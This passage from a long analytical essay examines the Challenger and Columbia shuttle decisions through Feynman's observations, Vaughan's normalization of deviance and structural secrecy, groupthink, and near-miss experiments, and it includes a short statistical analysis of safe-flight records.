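After serving on the Commission, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote the appendix *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, which compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

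Feynman thought that past flights had given NASA false confidence. Reviewers accepted a known risk, and when the shuttle came back, they cited its return as evidence that they could safely accept the risk again. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The joint's designers had not expected any erosion or blow-by, so the damage showed that the joint was behaving in a way nobody fully understood and could behave worse on the next flight.

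He also objected to the erosion margin that Thiokol's managers relied on in their caucus, which officials called a "safety factor of three". Engineers use that term for a bridge that could carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Similarly, the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant they had no margin left.

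He was also unimpressed by the computer model for predicting erosion. In the model, erosion was proportional to the heat reaching the rubber raised to the power of 0.58, an exponent chosen because it best fit data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising, even before considering the unpredictable strength of the gas jet.

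Feynman then looked for the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines and found it in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA seemed to have started with the Federal Aviation Administration's rule, under which a part could fly for a given time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. The FAA counted a crack as a failure. When some blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit, which removed the factor of two.

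NASA defended the new limit by pointing out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman was looking for lapses of this kind, so finding one is not surprising. Still, the engines had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, so the example does not depend on hindsight.

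William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: fine-tuning the odds until something breaks*, argued that success can make failure more likely. After a run of successes, people in an organization come to think their safety margins are larger than necessary, so they trim them to save time or money. If nothing goes wrong, a further cut seems reasonable. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and it continues until something breaks. The people involved need not be careless, because they are trying to learn from experience, but they cannot tell from a successful flight how close it came to failing.

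### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan studied corporate crime before she studied the launch decision. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that in 1986 she was writing a book comparing misconduct in different settings and wanted a case from an organization that did not seek profit. She had already developed a theory that competition and scarce resources put pressure on organizations to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities to do so, and regulators fail to stop them.

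The Commission had described budget cuts, a demanding schedule, ignored warnings and broken rules. NASA's managers looked like what Vaughan called amoral calculators, people who know that an action is dangerous or forbidden but go ahead because they expect to gain from it.

Vaughan's hypothesis required actual rule violations, so in the 13th month of the project she compared the three most controversial cases with NASA's written procedures. In all three, the managers had done what the procedures allowed. She then gave up the hypothesis and started again.

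One of the three cases was Lawrence Mulloy's decision to waive the 1985 launch constraint before six flights in a row. In video recordings of the hearings, Vaughan saw Commission members angrily ask why he would "waive" a constraint, as if the word meant ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a formal exception. Vaughan, much like Mulloy, understood a constraint as a requirement for extra review, not a ban on launching. On this reading, the six waivers showed that Mulloy had followed the procedure.

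Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, went further and wrote that NASA's managers had followed every rule on launch decisions, both in the years before the accident and on the night before the launch. That claim is too strong, because the rules required Mulloy to report the launch constraint to the next level and he apparently never did. Some of the other alleged violations were disputes about what the rules meant. Mulloy and Arnold Aldrich, for example, disagreed about whether Marshall had to pass on Thiokol's objection.

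The Commission was also shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters, the only charts it had asked for. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, then found a 1981 NASA document, "The Acceptable Risk Process", that explained them. The shuttle was experimental, so some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could. Before each flight they had to decide whether to accept it. The words on a chart meant that engineers had gone through this process, but they could still have misjudged the risk.

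Vaughan interpreted Roger Boisjoly's July 1985 memo, which warned of a "catastrophe", in a similar way. The word was one of NASA's official categories for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. In her view, managers who saw the word every day did not take it as a special warning. This may well explain their reaction, but it understates the memo, which also called the current policy a mistake.

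### Vaughan's sources and method

The Commission's investigation had left an unusually large archive, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Vaughan also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for every launch. She had no training in engineering, and Boisjoly and Leon Ray of Marshall explained the difficult parts to her by telephone.

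Vaughan called her method historical ethnography. An ethnographer normally lives among a group to learn how its members see the world, and she tried to learn this from documents. She worked through the booster decisions in chronological order and compared what people later said about each one with what they had written or signed at the time.

Vaughan did not interview the five key NASA managers until 1992. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she expected hindsight to distort what people said about such a public event, so she wanted to form her own understanding from the documents first. Her first interviews with them lasted four to eight hours each.

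Vaughan published the results in 1996 as *The Challenger Launch Decision*. It concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, because the people who approved it believed the joint was an acceptable risk. She explained how a small group of specialists formed this belief, why their working conditions encouraged it, and why nobody outside the group corrected it.

### The normalization of deviance

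The specialists were the managers and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol who assessed the boosters before each flight. Vaughan found that they had gone through the same five steps again and again. Flight 51-C, the cold launch of January 1985, is an example:

1. A danger signal appeared. Inspectors found that hot gas had passed the primary O-rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them.
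2. Managers officially recognized the risk. Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a full history of the damage before the next flight.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol reported that cold had made blow-by more likely, but argued that the joint could tolerate it.
4. Managers officially accepted the risk at the Level I review on 21 February.
5. The shuttle flew again in April and returned safely.

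The safe return then seemed to confirm that the review had been right, and it set a precedent. At the next review, the group only had to ask whether any new damage was worse than the damage it had already accepted, not whether damage was acceptable at all. Vaughan therefore considered the first acceptance, after the second shuttle flight in 1981, the most important, and one manager told her that after it "you can't go back".

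In Vaughan's account of the O-rings, "deviance" refers mainly to hardware that departed from its expected performance and to decisions that looked deviant to outsiders after the accident, not to people breaking rules. Popular accounts often miss this distinction. Columbia Magazine, for instance, describes normalization of deviance at NASA as the process by which departures from safety protocols become ingrained, which is close to the theory Vaughan abandoned.

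Vaughan was most surprised to find that the Thiokol engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had written the earlier risk assessments that recommended flying. She considered whether managers had bullied them into it, but concluded that managers and engineers had agreed. This is strong evidence against the idea that reckless managers had spent years overruling cautious engineers.

But the agreement was less complete than it appeared in the official reviews. Ray had objected to the design repeatedly in the late 1970s, and by late 1985 Robert Ebeling privately thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. One engineer told government investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the flights, but added that he was "not of that grade structure". An engineer could thus have serious doubts that never appeared as opposition in a formal review.

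Vaughan rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers had analysed the damage after each flight rather than simply trusting to luck. Feynman knew about this analysis but argued that it did not justify their confidence, and he wrote that officials had "fooled themselves". He and Vaughan were closer on motive than her criticism implies, since both described people who sincerely believed a bad argument.

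### The culture of production

Normalization explains how the group kept accepting damage, but not why it went on flying without understanding the cause. Vaughan traced this to decisions made in Washington years earlier. Congress had been generous to NASA during the Apollo Moon program. After Apollo ended, NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself, carrying satellites and people into space like a bus. Continued funding came to depend on frequent launches. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", meaning that the test period was over.

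Nobody had to order the booster engineers to cut corners. According to Vaughan, they worked under three sets of expectations that together had much the same effect:

- From the Apollo years they had inherited a demanding technical culture, in which a launch recommendation needed quantitative data and a hunch was not enough.
- NASA's promises to Congress made them accountable for the schedule.
- NASA's bureaucracy expected them to follow a large number of procedures and document that they had done so.

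An engineer who felt uneasy about the joint needed data showing that it was unsafe before he could interrupt the schedule. Getting that data required tests, but NASA had little room for development tests on a vehicle it called operational. The data he already had seemed to show that the joint worked. The requirement for data, which was meant to make launches safer, therefore made them harder to stop. Following all the procedures also reassured people that they had done everything they could.

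The interviews support this. A booster manager told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". Another manager remembered being overwhelmed with paperwork as the launch rate rose. An engineer said he knew without being told that the schedule mattered, because he saw people working evenings and weekends.

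She also drew on earlier studies of the engineering profession. Engineers usually work for large organizations with tight budgets, and their training prepares them to accept their employer's goals and authority. They expect to settle for good-enough solutions. People with that background see compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job.

Vaughan argued that production pressure affected which problems people considered serious. This differs from the claim that NASA knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. She pointed out that NASA delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had postponed *Challenger*'s last flight three times and the flight before it seven times, and the booster engineers who opposed the launch had once caused a two-month delay. These delays showed that NASA was willing to stop for a problem it considered serious.

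Vaughan also argued, less convincingly, that if the managers had thought a morning launch unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. NASA's managers told Allan McDonald that they had already ruled out an afternoon launch because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas, so waiting was not as easy as she implied.

### Structural secrecy

NASA had a four-level review process and several safety offices whose staff were supposed to catch this kind of error. The Commission blamed Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan disagreed, because people throughout the program knew that the O-rings were being damaged. In her view, the way NASA divided its work and passed on information kept them from seeing how serious the damage was. She called this structural secrecy because it could happen without anyone hiding anything.

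Part of the problem was the order in which evidence arrived. Vaughan described three kinds of signal that were easy to dismiss:

| Signal | Why it lost its force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Good news followed the bad. | Engineers found damage and corrected what they thought was the cause, and the next few flights came back undamaged. |
| Weak | The circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. | Flight 51-C had spent three nights on the launch pad at about 20°F, which was extraordinary for Florida. |
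| Routine | It happened so often that people expected it. | By mid-1985 O-ring damage was appearing on almost every flight. |

Engineers knew that the higher leak-check pressure would cause more erosion, so when more appeared, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint. Vaughan wrote that the erosion was occurring exactly as they had predicted, but the damage to the nozzle joint of flight 51-B had far exceeded their projection.

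Information also lost detail on its way up. At the lowest level of the readiness review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the time the subject reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes. The contradictory data was gone, and senior officials saw mainly the conclusion that the risk was acceptable. They relied on the booster specialists for information, so their approval added authority to the conclusion without testing it.

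The safety staff had similar difficulties. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA's internal safety organization depended on the agency for its budget and authority, and could not run its own tests. An outside panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally. The safety staff were unlikely to hear about a problem unless engineers had already classified it as serious.

Structural secrecy explains the briefings after flight 51-C very well, since the warning about cold dropped out as the presentations got shorter. It is less good at explaining cases where someone chose to leave information out, even if organizational habits may have made the choice seem reasonable. Marshall evidently chose to omit the sentence about cold from the August 1985 briefing, and Stanley Reinartz decided not to call Aldrich.

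Vaughan thought the Commission had suffered from structural secrecy too. It had only three months, so its members relied on briefings from investigators and searched a huge database by name and keyword. By her count, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. The public therefore never heard from engineers who had favoured it.

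### The teleconference as conformity

Vaughan put together all the evidence about the teleconference only when she wrote the second-to-last part of her analysis. She used interviews with all 34 participants. She expected to find another mistake, but was surprised that it had the same causes as the earlier ones. In her words, "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster."

NASA had never launched in such cold weather or decided on a launch by teleconference, and Thiokol's engineers had never recommended against a launch the night before it was scheduled. But according to Vaughan, everyone still followed the usual rules. She compared them to firefighters who keep hold of their heavy tools while running from a fire because they are used to carrying them.

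The schedule influenced the engineers before the call began. They knew crews would start fuelling the shuttle at about 12:30 a.m., and that cancelling after that would mean draining the tank, which was slow and expensive. So they set themselves an early deadline. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. The people writing the final recommendation had not seen all the data charts.

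The charts contained all three kinds of signal that were easy to dismiss. They sent a mixed signal because the 53°F limit appeared alongside data that seemed to contradict it. Some charts were routine because Thiokol had used them earlier to support launching. The limit itself was a weak signal because it rested on observation rather than calculation. Vaughan reports that all but two of the engineers agreed afterwards that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade the managers.

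Three of NASA's normal rules then worked against the engineers:

- **Quantified evidence.** Marshall's managers usually attacked a contractor's analysis to find its weaknesses, and expected numbers in reply. They would have had to defend a 53°F limit to their superiors, and it would have applied to every future launch. Boisjoly had no such numbers to give.
- **Hierarchy.** People left the talking to those whose position entitled them to speak. In the caucus, senior managers took over and the engineers had no new data with which to resist them. Some people in Huntsville and Florida had useful information or opinions but kept quiet for the same reason.
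- **Contractor responsibility.** Thiokol was responsible for recommending whether its motor should fly, and Marshall for testing that recommendation. Once Thiokol changed its mind, Marshall's managers had the approval that the procedure required.

The telephone made this worse. Thiokol's engineers did not know that during the caucus, people at the other two sites thought NASA was about to cancel the launch, and that Marshall's top decision-maker was listing the people he would have to call.

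Vaughan's account also suggests how the burden of proof could have been reversed, as Robert Lund described, without anyone intending it. NASA had always demanded quantitative evidence, but until then contractors had been trying to show that their hardware was ready. When Marshall demanded the same evidence from engineers who wanted to delay, launching became the default. Vaughan thought that concern and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, though not to approve one.

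Marshall's usual standard of evidence cannot by itself explain why managers there questioned Thiokol's advice against launching for about two hours but accepted the company's advice to launch within minutes. If they were simply applying that standard, they should have applied it to the second recommendation too. In the fax recommending launch, Joe Kilminster conceded much of Boisjoly's argument and relied mainly on the erosion margin that Feynman later discredited.

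### What Vaughan says about groupthink

According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, groupthink was the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared. But when Vaughan described in her 2004 article how she had developed her theory, she did not mention groupthink or Irving Janis. She was trying to replace the Commission's explanation, which she understood as a story about amoral calculators.

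Vaughan's use of the word "conformity" can make the two theories sound more alike than they are. Janis was concerned with people who go along with their group to preserve agreement. Vaughan meant that people followed the rules and shared assumptions of their organization and profession, which they could do while arguing fiercely. She described the teleconference as heated and adversarial but thought all sides had behaved as NASA's culture required.

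Janis and Vaughan also differed on how to improve such a meeting. Janis recommended more criticism, for example from an appointed devil's advocate. Vaughan thought the adversarial style was part of the problem, because it suited a case with plenty of data and this one had little. She suggested that the participants might have reached a different decision if they had worked together, regardless of rank, to interpret the evidence they had. But she agreed with Janis that people with relevant doubts needed an easier way to raise them.

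### Objections to the theory

Critics can reasonably complain that the theory is too elastic. It relies heavily on organizational culture, which the political scientist Todd La Porte calls a "slippery concept" in *NASA Cultures*. Vaughan has applied normalization of deviance to couples who drift apart, child abuse in foster families and changes in political ideology. She suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change". If so, finding it in an organization does little to show whether that organization is in danger.

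She replies that a researcher should first explain each case in detail and on its own terms, and only then compare it with others, looking for differences as well as similarities. She also says that no single part of the theory was enough to explain NASA's decisions. This is a good answer for the O-rings, where other researchers can check the five steps against dated documents, but it is less convincing for the wider uses. She also found that the NASA case matched her earlier theory of misconduct remarkably well, although she had concluded that it was not misconduct, so that theory cannot be used to tell misconduct from cases like NASA's.

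Another objection is that only hindsight makes the accepted damage look deviant. Vaughan accused the Commission of relying on hindsight. To avoid this herself, she reconstructed the decisions in order from documents written before the accident. She could also define deviance without referring to the outcome. The design specifications did not allow erosion, so the damage was already a deviation in 1981.

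Vaughan chose to study the O-rings because they had destroyed a shuttle. NASA accepted anomalies in many other parts, and most of them never caused an accident. She did not systematically compare the O-ring decisions with decisions about those parts, so her study cannot show how often normalization leads to disaster or how to recognize a dangerous case in advance. Groupthink research had a similar weakness.

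Her effort to avoid hindsight may also have led her to understate warnings from the time. She wrote that after flight 51-C the engineers had no evidence that temperature had caused the damage. They lacked proof, but Thiokol's review had already identified cold as a danger.

The most serious objection is that the theory excuses the managers. If culture and structure produced the decision, it is hard to say what any individual should have done differently. Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." As the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, he had good reason to insist that people could choose. Vaughan also wrote in her book that senior NASA officials had deliberately weakened the agency's safety system, which is hard to attribute to drift.

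Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review of the case by an aviation safety consultancy, notes that McDonald, in his memoir, accuses some people at NASA and Thiokol of untruthful behaviour after the disaster. This is a reason to be cautious about their accounts of what they had believed before the launch, and it makes Vaughan's use of earlier documents more valuable. It does not show that they knowingly took a deadly risk, since people may lie to protect themselves after an honest mistake.

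Vaughan replied that explaining a decision is different from excusing it, and that concentrating on middle managers had protected more powerful people. She blamed the top officials who had made political bargains, set impossible goals and cut resources, but had escaped most of the publicity. In *System Effects*, she also criticized the Commission for not discussing how managers' power had stifled engineers' input.

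Vaughan's main concern was prevention. NASA moved or retired the managers the Commission had criticized, but she argued that their replacements would face the same budgets, schedules and rules, and would probably make the same kind of mistake. She ended her book by warning that NASA was under financial strain again and that few of its 1986 leaders remained.

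## Columbia and experiments on near misses, 2003 onwards

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning from orbit, killing all seven people aboard. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. By then NASA had redesigned the booster joint and replaced the managers of 1986, so the accident was a second case in which to look for the causes people had proposed for the *Challenger* accident.

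### How foam became a maintenance problem

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so without insulation, ice would have formed on it, broken off at launch and damaged the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the design requirements allowed almost no debris from the critical parts of the tank. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, and a thumbnail could mark some of its tiles.

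*Columbia*'s first flight in 1981 violated the requirement, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known how much debris to expect. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later flight. When Arnold Aldrich testified about *Challenger* in 1986, he used foam damage as an example of how well the program managed risk.

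Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of hand-shaped foam over a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank. When NASA declared damage an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to fix the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. Over 20 years, the ways of meeting that rule became less demanding:

| Flight | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | First known loss of bipod foam, a piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles; the review papers mentioned no correction to the foam |
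| STS-50, June 1992 | Bipod foam caused the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another said it was not a safety issue |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Damage across a large area of tiles | Called it "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Bipod foam hit a booster and gouged its insulation | Declared no anomaly and assigned an "action" to find the cause |

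The last change had immediate consequences. NASA's photo analysts had recommended declaring an anomaly after STS-112, but the shuttle program's managers assigned an action instead and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the chance of losing more was no higher or lower than before. NASA's safety office put the chance of the ramp staying intact at 99 percent. The Board later found that foam had come off the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. That count includes *Columbia*'s last flight and two losses that nobody had noticed at the time. The reviewers objected to the claim that foam was not a safety issue and changed the label to "accepted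 risk", but they approved the flight without any change to the tank.

NASA was also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded that this deadline may have influenced how NASA handled the STS-112 damage. The Board's caution seems right because, although employees described heavy pressure, it cited no manager who admitted downgrading the problem to save time.

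### The refused requests for images

Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after *Columbia*'s launch. No camera had recorded the impact clearly, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. They made three requests, each to a different manager. The last came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike.

On 21 January one manager asked the Defense Department what it would take to get pictures, and the next morning another manager asked the department to start planning to take them. NASA cancelled the effort within 90 minutes of the second call. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had called several managers to ask whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none of them did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures.

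A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked the team's members what this meant, most shrugged. They needed images to find out how serious the damage was, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get them. Rocha wrote an e-mail saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

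The team therefore relied on Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris would cut into a tile. Engineers had tested it on pieces of up to three cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile itself. The team discounted this prediction because the formula had overestimated damage in small tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer.

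The analysis of the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels, was weaker still. According to a similar formula, based on tests with ice, debris would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Analysts judged that the foam would not go through, because it is less dense than ice, and ran no further analysis of the panels.

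On 24 January the team explained its results and their many uncertainties to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. The briefing was so crowded that people stood in the hallway. An hour later McCormack summarized it for Ham's team without any charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham restated this as a need to repair tiles after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the debris strike.

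The Columbia engineers opposed their managers less than Thiokol's had. They had asked for images, whereas Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson had argued against a launch. On 27 January Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed there was no safety issue, although most of the engineers still wanted the images. Ham believed that little could be done about any damage. The Board later worked out a repair and rescue scenario that might have brought the crew home, but during the flight nobody had enough evidence of damage to start on one.

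### What recurred from *Challenger*

In Chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents. It concluded that NASA had normalized foam damage in the same way as O-ring damage, and that the first decision to tolerate it set a precedent for the rest. The chapter likens the growing range of accepted damage to an "elastic waistband".

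It found that the burden of proof was reversed in both cases. Engineers had to demonstrate danger with numbers, but they lacked the tests to produce them because earlier decisions had treated the problem as minor. Cost and schedule again competed with safety. The warnings again lost their uncertainties as they moved up the hierarchy, and when the person in charge asked for further comments, the worried engineers said nothing.

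The two cases also differed. Thiokol's engineers had only an evening to argue their case, in a single teleconference that followed the habits of a formal review. *Columbia*'s engineers had two weeks and exchanged ideas freely across several NASA centres, but had no clear way to reach the decision-makers. Safety staff, whom nobody had invited to the 1986 teleconference, attended the meetings in 2003 and agreed with the analysis. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one about the O-rings.

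Diane Vaughan largely wrote this chapter, so it does not independently confirm her theory. She worked for the Board as a researcher and writer, and the Board used her findings on *Challenger* as its basis for comparison. The e-mails, logs and transcripts from *Columbia*'s flight are better evidence, since readers can interpret them without adopting her terms.

The chapter also overstates the parallel. In 1982 NASA officially raised the booster joint from Criticality 1R to 1, though some tracking systems still showed 1R. The chapter states the reverse, that NASA demoted the joint from 1 to 1R before *Challenger*, much as it later downgraded foam.

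A comparison in Chapter 8 partly answers the complaint that Vaughan had studied only a problem that ended in disaster. NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found wiring faults and when it found cracked metal balls in the supports of the shuttle's fuel lines. Engineers could see how those faults might destroy a shuttle. NASA was under the same pressures in these cases, so its decisions to stop support Vaughan's claim that the outcome depended on how people had classified the danger. However, the Board examined these cases in much less detail than the foam problem.

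### Groupthink in the *Columbia* decisions

*NASA and the Columbia Disaster: Decision-making by Groupthink?* (2003), by Claudia Ferraris and Rodney Carveth, applied Irving Janis's theory to the accident. The Board's record supports this reading. On 21 January, before the damage analysis was finished, Ham told her team that there was not much anyone could do about the strike. On 24 January, about 25 minutes before the team heard the analysis, it heard that the crew had already been told there were "no concerns".

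Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, came close to being what Janis called a mindguard. He assured senior managers that the damage would be minor and that they did not need images. They accepted his assurances although he was not an expert on the carbon panels. The Board wrote that he used his personal network to "snuff out dissent". Rocha censored himself by not sending his e-mail, and nobody polled the engineers or brought in outsiders to challenge the managers' view.

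But several of these facts have another explanation. Rocha kept quiet because of the chain of command, which can silence someone without any loyalty to a close-knit group. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times in 16 days, with some members taking part by telephone. Ham cancelled the request for images after a series of calls, without a group discussion in which a desire to agree could have decided the matter. The record fits the part of Janis's theory that experiments support best, the effect of a leader who makes a preference clear, but offers much less evidence for cohesion.

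Ham's e-mails fit neither theory well. On 21 January she reread the argument for flying after STS-112 and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". She was still thinking critically about foam and had not simply absorbed the accepted view of it. But she was due to help manage the next launch, and the Board concluded that her main concern was whether a bad argument would delay that flight.

### Experiments on near misses

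People could see each safe landing with damaged tiles as proof of the shuttle's strength or as a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which interpretation people prefer. They defined a near miss as an event that would have been a failure but for chance.

In one experiment, students and people working for NASA and its contractors judged the manager of an imaginary unmanned space mission. The manager had made the same doubtful decisions in every version, such as skipping a review because time was short. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it had a serious problem and survived only by luck, and some that the same problem destroyed it. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and much lower when it was destroyed.

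The low rating for failure is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The high rating for the near miss is more relevant to NASA, because participants gave the manager credit for the result even though they knew about the problem and knew that luck had saved the mission.

Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover during a storm that might wreck its wheels. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a stated probability feel less threatening without changing anyone's belief about the number.

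Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on what people notice about a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they studied responses to hazards such as hurricanes. People took more risk when a near miss looked like a disaster that did not happen, but became more careful when the details showed that one almost had.

Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. Using records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. The study is useful support for the laboratory findings because the airlines had money and lives at stake, though the records cannot show what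 anyone was thinking.

These experiments test one part of Vaughan's account, the step in which a person infers from survival that a risk is acceptable. They support Richard Feynman's warning about past success equally well. They do not test Vaughan's claims about organizations, because the participants had no superiors to persuade, no schedule to keep, and no four levels of review to pass a warning through. The participants also read a short description and answered within minutes, while NASA's engineers spent years analysing the damage. The bias could have made a weak analysis feel adequate, but the experiments cannot show how much it contributed to either accident.

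### What 24 successful flights prove

*Challenger*'s last launch followed 24 flights without the loss of a shuttle. Suppose that each flight had the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

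*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A perfect record of 24 flights was therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 11.7 percent per flight, or roughly one loss in nine launches. The true risk may have been far lower, but no one could tell that from the record alone.

The 24 safe flights also could not settle the disagreement that Feynman found between engineers, who put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, and managers, who put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent by the engineers' estimate and almost 100 percent by the managers'. NASA would have needed nearly 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the upper limit on the risk down to the managers' figure.

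Between the two accidents the shuttle flew 87 times without a loss, which lowers the limit to 3.4 percent. But most of those flights give little evidence about the danger of a strike by a large piece of foam. When the tank project defended its record before STS-113, it cited 112 flights, of which only three were known to have lost bipod foam. Three safe returns give an upper limit of 63 percent for the chance that such a loss destroys the shuttle. Even that limit assumes the next piece would be about as large and hit a similar place.

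The calculation also uses only one fact about each flight, which is whether the shuttle came back. A near miss, such as a flight on which gas got past an O-ring, therefore counts as a success, just like a flight with clean joints. Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged near misses in much the same way.

A bigger difficulty for *Challenger* is that the formula applies only if the next flight is like the earlier ones. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F, 24 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. With no comparable flights, the exponent is zero, and (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever the value of *p*, so the flight record sets no upper limit on *p*.

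Any estimate for 29°F had to come from tests of the joint or from extending a trend well beyond the data. The 24 earlier flights were evidence of safety only if temperature had little effect on the seal, and Thiokol's engineers disputed that.

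## Which explanation fits the reversal better

Groupthink and normalization of deviance would both produce confident managers who explain away a warning, so finding such managers in the record does not favour either theory. The theories make different predictions on five points:

1. If Diane Vaughan is right, the managers brought a mistaken standard with them to the teleconference. If Irving Janis's theory applies, they went wrong mainly in the meeting itself.
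2. Groupthink keeps people from voicing doubts. In Vaughan's account, engineers can voice them fully and still lose the argument.
3. Groupthink requires a cohesive group, and normalization does not.
4. In Vaughan's account, NASA's rules of evidence could defeat an objection even if nobody in the meeting was trying to agree.
5. Janis's remedies should have changed the result if groupthink caused it. They should have made much less difference if everyone shared the same wrong standard.

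The table applies these points to six moments between the afternoon of 27 January and the launch.

| Moment | Point at issue | What happened | Closer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advice not to launch | Withheld dissent | Thiokol's engineers objected on paper, and their vice president backed them. | Vaughan's |
| Marshall's challenge | Age of the error | Lawrence Mulloy defended launch rules under which 24 shuttles had flown. | Vaughan's |
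| Shift in the burden of proof | Rules of evidence | Marshall asked for numbers that no test had produced. | Vaughan's |
| Four managers' decision | Cohesion and leadership | Jerald Mason asked three vice presidents for their views, and Robert Lund changed sides. | Groupthink, in a reduced form |
| Silence when the call resumed | Withheld dissent | Some people had already argued and lost. Others had never spoken. | Each in part |
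| Failure to inform Level II | Rules of reporting | Mulloy relied on the reporting rules, but a colleague had proposed a warning. | Vaughan's, with reservations |

### The advice and the challenge to it

In one afternoon, Thiokol's engineers prepared a written recommendation against launching. Lund presented it to NASA, and Joe Kilminster at first refused to overrule it. A group that suppresses doubts to preserve agreement would not send its main customer such a recommendation. Groupthink therefore cannot explain this part of the evening, only what happened later, if it applies at all.

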